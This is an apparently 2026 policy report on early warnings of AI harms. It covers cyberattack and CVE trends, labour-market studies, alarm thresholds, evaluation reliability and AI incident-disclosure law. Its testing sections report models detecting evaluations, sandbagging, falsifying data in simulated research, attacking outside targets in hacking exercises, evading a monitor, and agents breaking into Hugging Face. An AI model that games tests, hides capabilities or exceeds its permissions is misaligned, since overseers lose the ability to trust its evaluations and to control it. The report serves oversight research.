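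But the same tools were available to people attacking American companies. An analyst quoted in a Financial Times article summarised by TRT Haber estimated that Japan had about half as many reported cases per head as the United States from January to September, and 43 per cent more in October. AI probably made the attacks cheaper, but that alone doesn't explain the reversal. Attackers may have discovered that Japanese companies were poorly defended, or AI translation may have removed a language barrier that used to protect them.

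### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

Each publicly disclosed software flaw receives an identifier called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by mid-November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 and the website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, listed 57,883 for the first eight months of 2026, or about 7,000 a month. To reach the November totals, the rate must have more than doubled since then, to around 16,000 a month.

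This was more than forecasters expected, though within the range they had given. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reported in February that FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, predicted about 59,000 CVEs for the year, with an upper bound near 118,000. By June FIRST had raised its central forecast to 66,000, which was still far too low.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the rise in catalogued flaws to people searching for them with AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 of the year's flaws, so the activity is spread widely. Changes in record-keeping have also inflated the total. GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding old flaws to the catalogue, and more organisations can now issue identifiers, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

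The publication of a software flaw is often good news, because it can mean that the flaw has been fixed. In July, Google fixed 433 flaws in one update of its Chrome browser, compared with 11 in a similar update a year before, and its own staff had found 401 of the 433, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone who has installed the update.

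The number of flaws that attackers exploit is more informative about harm. VulnCheck puts the share of flaws exploited at a steady 1.4 per cent or so. Flaws found with AI don't appear to be unusually dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 of them, or 1.3 per cent, by the middle of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

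Many more flaws are being exploited, because the total number of flaws has grown much larger while the share exploited has stayed steady. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Nearly 500 of the 2026 additions came in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month, which implies a rate of about 190 a month since the start of July.

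This weakens the reassurance several experts offered in the summer. Business Standard reported in July that the US government's shorter list of exploited flaws had not grown faster than before, and a VulnCheck researcher thought the evidence favoured defenders, but both were describing the months before the rise.

The number of exploited flaws is safer to use than the percentage of published flaws that are exploited. Zero Day Clock does not calculate that percentage, because more organizations can now issue identifiers for flaws, which has increased the published total without affecting the exploited total. The percentage could stay level or fall while attacks became more common.

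Estimates of attackers' speed are harder to reconcile. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. An adviser at another firm, Recorded Future, told Business Standard that attackers' average time had fallen from 72 hours to 24. Attacks are getting faster on both measures, but the firms must be timing different things. A hospital can't use either number to decide how quickly it has to install a fix.

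AI clearly plays a part in discovering flaws, but its part in exploiting them is much less clear. Exploitation lists record that someone used a flaw, with little information about which tools helped. These lists would also miss most of what the NCSC warned about in November, because those attackers relied on leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, none of which has a CVE.

### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

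Harm to employment hardly appears in the incident databases. Only 5 of the 148 incidents in the summer batch concerned jobs, prices or the scoring of applicants. A newspaper can report a mass layoff, but when graduates get no interviews, the harm is slow and continuing, and economists look for it in payroll and tax records.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether AI has begun to harm workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, asked Danish workers whether they used AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours.

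| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Monthly payroll records of millions of workers, to mid-2025 | Surveys in late 2023 and 2024 of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations |
| Comparison | Jobs that AI could largely do against other jobs, by age group and within firms | Chatbot users against non-users, before and after chatbots arrived |
| Result | A 13 per cent relative fall in employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | No significant effect on pay or hours, and probably none above 1 per cent |
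| Blind spot | Whether the workers or their employers used AI | People who were never hired |

A "relative" fall in employment can be larger or smaller than the percentage of jobs lost. Suppose a firm employs 100 young programmers and 100 young warehouse workers, and a year later has 80 and 92. The number of programmers has fallen by 20 per cent, but the firm was shrinking anyway. Relative to the number of warehouse workers, the number of programmers has fallen by 13 per cent (80/92 = 0.87).

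Both studies could be right. Employers that give their existing staff chatbots and stop recruiting juniors would produce the American result without changing the pay of anyone in the Danish survey. The Danes reported saving only about 3 per cent of their time, which is too little to make many people redundant. They answered before AI agents could do long pieces of work alone, so the Danish result is weak evidence about 2026.

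A November 2025 revision of the American paper put the fall at 16 per cent. *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026 by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young ones. That is roughly what one would expect if AI affects hiring first.

A weak economy could produce much the same pattern. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when American interest rates were rising quickly and technology companies were ending a long period of heavy hiring. Both would have hurt young programmers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result held when they left out technology firms, and comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of any shock that hits all its staff equally, but not of one that hits programmers hardest, such as a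 decision to cancel software projects.

Data on software output would help show whether AI or a weak economy is reducing programming jobs. A company that cuts programmers because of a weak economy should produce less software, while one that replaces them with AI should produce as much as before, or more. If AI is the cause, job losses should also be greatest at the firms that use it most, and should grow as models improve. A decline that was largely over by 2023, when the best models could manage programming tasks of only a few minutes, would be hard to blame on AI. If the economy was responsible, junior hiring should recover once borrowing becomes cheaper and demand returns.

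These tests can still mislead. Some employers may stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work next year, and those jobs would then disappear before AI can do them.

### Borrowing to build AI

AI would also cause economic harm if it earned less than investors expect. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, so that trouble at either company soon spreads to the other. In an entry dated 1 December, the OECD monitor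 records a warning from Denmark's central bank about the financial sector's exposure to AI companies.

These warnings about exposure and vulnerability are useful even if nobody can predict the date of a crash. Debt is one of the few leading indicators among the economic series because it builds up before any loss occurs. But the total doesn't show who would bear the losses. A pension regulator, for example, would need to know how much of the debt its own country's funds hold, including through private lenders that publish little.

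### Which figures can warn the next country?

Data on exploited software flaws are the most useful for countries that attackers have not reached, because the same software is used everywhere. French investigators found refrigeration controllers made by Dixell among the equipment that saboteurs had compromised at about 700 supermarkets, Clubic reports. VulnCheck separately published 14 flaws in one of these controllers, and its decoy systems recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour 40 minutes after the details appeared in a US database. AI may not have been involved, but the warning works the same way whether or not it was. Any country whose supermarkets use the device now knows what to disconnect from the internet, though opportunistic attackers leave very little time. A single flaw in very common software, such as one of the October flaws in the PHP language, can matter more than thousands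 of others.

Japan's breach reports could give other countries weeks of warning if the regulator publishes them quickly. It released preliminary figures for the first time this autumn. Reports had already passed their spring level in July, so a monthly bulletin would have shown the trend well before October. Japan had few attacks in September but more per head than the United States a month later, which is itself a warning to other countries. The October figures came too late for Britain, where attacks were rising from September. They could still have helped Canada and Greece, which appear in the OECD monitor at the start of December after AI-assisted attacks on government systems, unless those attacks began much earlier than the reports.

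The incident databases can alert people to new methods. In January 2026, scammers sent a couple in Florida an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy and asked for money to pay a vet. Scammers tried the same thing on another Florida family in April. Two cases are too few to show how common the scam is, but they are enough for an animal shelter in Ireland or Brazil to warn people who post notices about lost pets. The databases could alert people to the Kosovo videos only after someone had read the local press.

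Labour data gives the earliest warning, but also the least certain. If American firms are hiring fewer junior programmers because AI does the work, they will probably also buy less programming work from companies in India or the Philippines. Officials there could watch US payroll data alongside new outsourcing contracts, which should fall before local employment does. They would still have to work out whether American customers were replacing people with AI or were short of money, because retraining would help much more in the first case.

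## How far can the warnings be trusted?

People testing AI can miss a real danger or raise an alarm about one that doesn't exist. Anyone who has to respond needs to know roughly how often each error happens in order to judge how likely a danger is, whether or not testers have raised an alarm.

### Two errors and one threshold

Dangerous and harmless models usually have overlapping test scores. If dangerous models score between 60 and 90 on a test and harmless ones score between 30 and 70, a threshold of 60 flags every dangerous model but also some harmless ones. Raising the threshold to just above 70 avoids flagging any harmless models but misses some dangerous ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better test reduces both.

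Catching more events in advance can mean accepting many more false alerts. In *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), researchers tried to predict rare events in financial markets. When they aimed for one false alert per security every two years, they caught 11.5 per cent of the events in advance. Aiming for one a year raised this to 24.1 per cent, and two a year to 42.5 per cent.

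How far an alarm can be trusted depends on how rare the danger is as well as how accurate the test is. Suppose a serious new danger is present in 2 per cent of quarters (three-month periods), and a test detects it 90 per cent of the time but also gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe quarters. In 1,000 quarters, the test detects the danger in 18 of the 20 dangerous quarters and gives false alarms in 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are true, because safe quarters outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1.

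The middle row of this table is the same test. The other rows show what might happen if the testers moved its threshold.

| Threshold | Dangers detected | False alarms in safe quarters | Alarms per 1,000 quarters | Share of alarms that are true | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 30% | 314 | 6% | 0.4 |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 116 | 15.5% | 2 |
| High | 60% | 2% | 32 | 38% | 8 |

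For extremely rare dangers, every alarm so far may have been false. OpenAI uses an AI monitor to rate its models' misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), all the level-4 flags have been either false alarms or responses to artificial cases staff used to check the monitor.

A second test helps if it is independent of the first. Running an equally good test on the 116 medium-threshold alarms will confirm about 26, of which 16 are true, so a confirmed alarm is right 62 per cent of the time. However, the two tests together miss about four dangers instead of two. If the tests share a weakness, such as the same leaked questions, the second would repeat the first one's mistakes.

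### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

Forecasters have long used a simple rule to decide when a doubtful warning justifies action. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, and the harm has probability *p*, then it is worth acting when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a group of hospitals can prevent an attack costing £20 million by disconnecting its outside links for two days, at a cost of £1 million. The threshold for acting is then 1/20, or 5 per cent. An alarm with a 15.5 per cent chance of being true is well above that threshold, so the hospitals should disconnect even though most such alarms will be false.

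| Policy over 1,000 quarters | Cost of precautions | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | £0 | £400 million | £400 million |
| Act on every alarm | £116 million | £40 million | £156 million |
| Act every quarter | £1,000 million | £0 | £1,000 million |

If an attack would cost only £5 million, the threshold rises to 20 per cent and the hospitals should ignore the same alarm. If it would cost more than about £124 million, they would do better with the test's low-threshold version, even though 94 per cent of its alarms are false. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes more generally that an alarm threshold is an economic quantity, and that people should be able to change it as the stakes change.

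Engineers in other fields reach similar conclusions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a study of how security staff sort alerts, sets the cost of a missed attack at ten times that of a false alarm, so staff should act when the probability of an attack is above 9.09 per cent. (This is the same rule if the cost of a miss is the loss minus the cost of the precaution.) The method in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) triggers warnings while the probability of failure is still low, because a collapse costs far more than closing the bridge.

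But some alarms are not worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems to be failing. For two robot-control models, stopping was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate was below 1.01 per cent for one and 0.45 per cent for the other. The actual rates were about 7 per cent, so letting the robots carry on would have been better.

The rule assumes that the recipient knows *p*, *C* and *L*, at least roughly, and measures costs and losses in the same unit. It also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If disconnecting prevents only half of it, the hospitals' threshold doubles to 10 per cent. The same party must bear both the cost and the loss, which is often untrue of AI, since a developer that delays a model bears the cost of a precaution that mostly protects other people. Finally, the rule minimises the average cost, which suits someone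 who faces many similar decisions and can survive each loss.

Nobody can average over many catastrophes, and a catastrophic loss makes the probability threshold too small to use. If £1 million could prevent a loss of £1 trillion, the rule would justify spending it at any probability above one in a million, but no one can tell whether the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster is one in a million or one in ten million. As Sarma and colleagues point out, this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, while the harms of excessive precaution are spread out and easy to overlook. For example, hasty rules could severely weaken defensive uses of AI, which might also lead to a catastrophe.

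Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that are useful in many possible futures, such as building the expertise to test AI systems. Other measures are useful only if the warning is correct, and among these it helps to choose ones that are easy to reverse. For example, delaying a release for two weeks while another team repeats the test is easier to justify on weak evidence than banning the model.

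### Models that recognise tests

The 90 per cent detection rate in the example was made up, and for most AI dangers nobody knows the real figure. One reason is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of records from tests and real use and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 times in 100. In all three families of commercial models, the newest model did best.

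Li and colleagues measured how well models can recognise a test when asked, but models often raise the possibility unprompted. Before its release in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one automated assessment, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). When the evaluation group Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest.

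These figures may be too low, because a model can detect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour either way, because Astra recognised the test so often and the testers had only three days. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a case from earlier in 2026, when Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar reason.

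A model can also cause a false alarm by behaving worse when it recognizes a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. It often considered that the setting might be fake, so it might have behaved better in a real one. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models sometimes appear to scheme because they are acting out what researchers seem to expect, though its evidence doesn't rule out real scheming. Misbehavior that depends on a model thinking its setting is fake can still be dangerous, because models in earlier security incidents attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that parts of those systems were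 simulated.

The main remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute's own set-up was realistic enough that models did little better than chance at telling its ordinary tasks from real use. However, one newer model was slightly better at spotting the scenarios that matter, which are designed to tempt it into sabotage.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff, letting Astra write a new final turn for each. When another model was asked to pick the original from two versions, it chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the replays, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original records, which came from a mixture of models. Replays are probably the best available evidence about everyday behaviour, but they are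 less informative about rare situations because ordinary office work contains so few of them.

### Models that hide what they can do

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute and two partner organisations tested whether people could catch it. One team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which. It missed one of the two and wrongly flagged all three honest models, so it was right about one model in five. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right.

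After training on a single correct example from a test, both underperforming models showed their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so the method was poor at identifying which models had been holding back. But testers who only want to know what a model can do don't need to identify those models, because they can train every model briefly before measuring it.

This was one game with one team, and the models' underperformance was artificial. Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging could be harder to undo. Their method also needs tasks with clear right answers and a developer willing to let testers train its model.

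Another method of detecting deliberate underperformance has worked less well. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 per cent right, so a score of 10 per cent suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this to detect patients who exaggerate their symptoms. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform tended to favour particular positions in the list of options rather than avoid the right answer, and their scores did not fall clearly below chance.

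Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to fail. However, OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform without the company's specialised monitor detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra normally does so, but it makes a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation less reassuring.

### Worn-out tests and weak attempts

Some tests stop being useful because models reach the top of the scale. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

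Other tests fail because their questions leak into training data, which makes models look more capable than they are. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from a well-known test 57 per cent of the time. Testers can keep questions private or replace them every month, but to avoid saturation the new questions must also be harder. The UN panel notes that few organisations have invested enough to build realistic, changing tests that would address both leaks and saturation.

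Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. Claude Fable 5 passed some sensitive requests to a weaker model as a safeguard. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 per cent of the tasks in one independent set of tests. An attacker who got past the safeguard could use the stronger model. Outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. Giving trusted testers a version without safeguards would solve most of this problem, but more people would then have access to a dangerous model.

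### How well have people predicted AI progress?

Most of the recorded errors in forecasts of AI test scores have been underestimates. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores a year ahead. Their central forecast for MATH, a set of competition maths problems, was about 13 per cent, but the actual score was about 50 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters again underestimated progress in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts did even worse.

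In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the experts were closer, but this record gives no good basis for trusting one group over the other. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions mostly concern mathematics and exam-style tests, and one surprise about language models could account for several misses.

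Nobody can yet check forecasts of human-level AI against the outcome, but their instability is a bad sign. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 296 researchers collectively gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2060. Among 49 people who had answered a similar survey three years earlier, the 50 per cent date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change that size in such a small group could be chance. Researchers asked for the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability gave much earlier dates than those asked for its probability by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that in a later, larger survey the 50 per cent date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before.

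People have also expected too much of AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower, although the programmers thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools, from early 2025, are long out of date, but the experiment shows how unreliable people's impressions of AI's usefulness can be. Late in 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast for general AI from about 2027 to about 2030.

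This suggests planning for capabilities to arrive sooner than the central forecast, while being more sceptical about how quickly they will change the economy. Forecasters could also make more predictions about the next few months and publish their scores, which would quickly expose any consistent bias. However, Sarma and colleagues caution that accuracy on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones.

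### When the testers have something to lose

Companies have reasons to slant their test results. The UN panel notes that AI developers largely design their own safety tests and choose which data governments see. Sarma and colleagues report that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers publish, which suggests that companies present their models' abilities favourably. For dangerous abilities, companies have an incentive to report low scores instead, because finding a danger may force them to delay a product.

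Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a test is independent of the companies whose models it measures. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a math test for AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a new model's score on the test.

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after disclosing security incidents. Such admissions make the reports more believable, but they don't replace outside checks. Sarma and colleagues want permanent funding for testers outside the companies and clear disclosure of who pays for each test. But Apollo had only three days with Astra, and funding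 alone would not have given it more time.

An indicator also tends to lose its value once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This applies to safety tests as well as tests of ability. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would attack something outside its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether this showed better behaviour or recognition of the test. OpenAI itself found that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded far more often in this test than in the replays of ordinary work. Testers can keep some tests secret and out of training, but every published result gives developers a little more to aim at.

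### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The cost-loss rule treats each alarm separately. But if people stop responding after many false alarms, each false alarm does harm beyond the wasted precaution, and a low threshold for warning becomes harder to defend. Weather researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect for decades, with mixed results.

The strongest evidence that false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings comes from American tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares areas with different shares of false warnings. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. The analysis controlled for tornado strength and several features of the population, though the areas may have differed in other ways.

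Surveys are more reassuring. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, questioned people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in the same summer. An unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on their decisions about the second. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, where most tornado warnings are false alarms. People's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the true rate in their county. A moderate rise in false alarms is therefore less likely to change their behaviour, though survey answers are weaker evidence than data on deaths.

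In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn ran an experiment close to the hospital example. Participants chose whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing the rate made little difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and their willingness to follow advice.

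Recipients of AI warnings will mostly be officials and security staff, who may get several alerts a week and could tire of them faster than people who hear a tornado siren twice a year. The experiment still suggests a simple improvement. An agency could, for example, tell hospitals that an attack has about one chance in six, say what the precaution would cost, and report afterwards whether the attack came. To state that chance honestly, the agency would need a record of its past alarms, and for most AI dangers nobody has started one.

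## How does a warning get from those who find it to those who can act?

The people who discover that an AI model is dangerous usually can't remove the danger alone. A tester may find that a model can break into the control systems of water companies, but only the makers of those systems can repair them, and only the water companies can install the repairs. Someone has to warn both groups, preferably without alerting attackers.

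### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities in the United States, after interviewing 66 experts. They define a dual-use capability as an AI ability that poses a serious risk to security or public safety, though it may also help with defence. The "finders" who discover one can be a developer's own staff, outside evaluators, government testers or independent researchers. They report it to a clearinghouse, which sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", such as government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order.

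The clearinghouse would save finders from working out which of many agencies to call. It would also cover dangers that no agency clearly owns, such as a model that can copy itself to other computers. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter memo to Congress, calls for reports of capabilities as well as incidents, because an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, while a capability report may come early enough to prevent it.

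By one estimate, 15 staff with a budget of $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Most would come from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models, which test those models roughly every quarter. Ten companies reporting quarterly on six kinds of danger would send 240 reports a year.

The best place for the office is less clear. The memo recommends the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls and was already receiving some test results in 2024. Companies might speak more freely to the government's AI Safety Institute, because it belonged to an agency with no regulatory powers, but an office there would have little power to make a reluctant company talk.

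Staff would need a common way to sort the reports. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting the method that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses for software flaws. It assigns each flaw an instruction such as "track", "attend" or "act" instead of a severity score. People would still have to agree on what the categories mean. One official might call a danger "high" if it could kill 10 people, and another only if it could kill 1,000. Dangers that threaten hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

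### One finding, from test to repair

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it is far better than earlier models at breaking into critical infrastructure. The timetable below shows how the news might travel if the targets were water companies. It is invented, except that a hostile state catches up after about a year.

| When | What happens | Who finds out | What they learn |
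|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The model breaks into a copy of a water plant's control system | The developer's testers and managers | The full result |
| Day 3 | The developer tightens security around the model and reports to the clearinghouse | Clearinghouse staff | What the model did and what the developer plans to do, but not how it trained the model |
| Day 4 | The clearinghouse forwards the report | CISA, which leads on cyber threats | The test results and whom to contact |
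| Day 14 | CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council | Senior officials | Which services are in danger |
| Months 1 to 6 | Agencies and the developer use the model to look for flaws | Makers of control systems | The flaws in their own products |
| Months 2 to 9 | The makers issue repairs | Water companies | That they must install an urgent update |
| About a year later | A hostile state builds a similar model and attacks | The attackers | That the most serious flaws have gone |

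The water companies don't need to know about the model, and the makers need to know only about flaws in their own products, which limits what anyone can leak.

A good outcome requires that attackers either don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. If the developer had already published the weights, a prompt report would provide much less time to respond.

A warning could also stall when one organisation passes it to another. CISA might have nobody able to repeat the test, or an outside evaluator and the developer might disagree about how serious the result is, with nobody to decide between them. O'Brien and colleagues found that nobody reporting a dual-use capability in 2024 faced a specified deadline. They pointed to American rules for cyber incidents as models for setting one. Those rules give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report and federal agencies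 one hour.

### Why a capability is harder to handle than a software flaw

The scheme borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of dealing with software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the details. If the researcher can't reach the maker, or many products share the flaw, an intermediary can pass the report on.

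Telling defenders first makes as much sense for AI as for software, though an AI capability often can't be patched the way a software flaw can. A developer can add safeguards to its model or withhold it, but that doesn't stop other developers from building one with the same ability.

O'Brien and colleagues' second scenario concerns a tool that designs viruses. University researchers testing it before release find that it can produce dangerous designs unlike any known pathogen, which would get past the checks that DNA makers run on orders. Other developers could probably build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. Before then, a government laboratory has to confirm the finding, the developer has to restrict access, and DNA makers need a new way to screen orders. Officials could also use the tool to design vaccines. Some of this work could easily take longer than a year.

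Someone who finds a danger in an AI system also can't threaten to publish it. When a software company ignores a researcher who reports a flaw, the researcher can set a date for publishing it, which gives the company a reason to hurry. Nobody could responsibly publish instructions for making a virus, so the pressure on an AI developer has to come from the law or the clearinghouse.

Even checking a finding may be illegal. To prove that a model's recipe for a banned drug works, someone would have to make the drug. A tester who got nuclear secrets out of a model might break the law by receiving them.

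### What the law requires

Legislators have so far concentrated on incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories of its safety chapter | Serious incident involving their model | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above | August 2025 |
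| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | Authorities where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The EU's scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | None | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
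| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | 1 January 2027 |

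EU law defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change those for general-purpose models. National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 73 will therefore have little to apply to for another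 year.

The amendment also changed where some reports go. A company that makes both a model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office must then promptly inform the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. For example, Irish officials could receive the notice about harm at a Portuguese hospital.

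The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model before it causes harm. The European Commission may then demand documents from the developer and test the model itself. National governments can comment on the alert through a board on which each has a seat. These alerts are the closest thing in EU law to a capability warning from outside the companies, but the experts need evidence, and the companies hold much of it.

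California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
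- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

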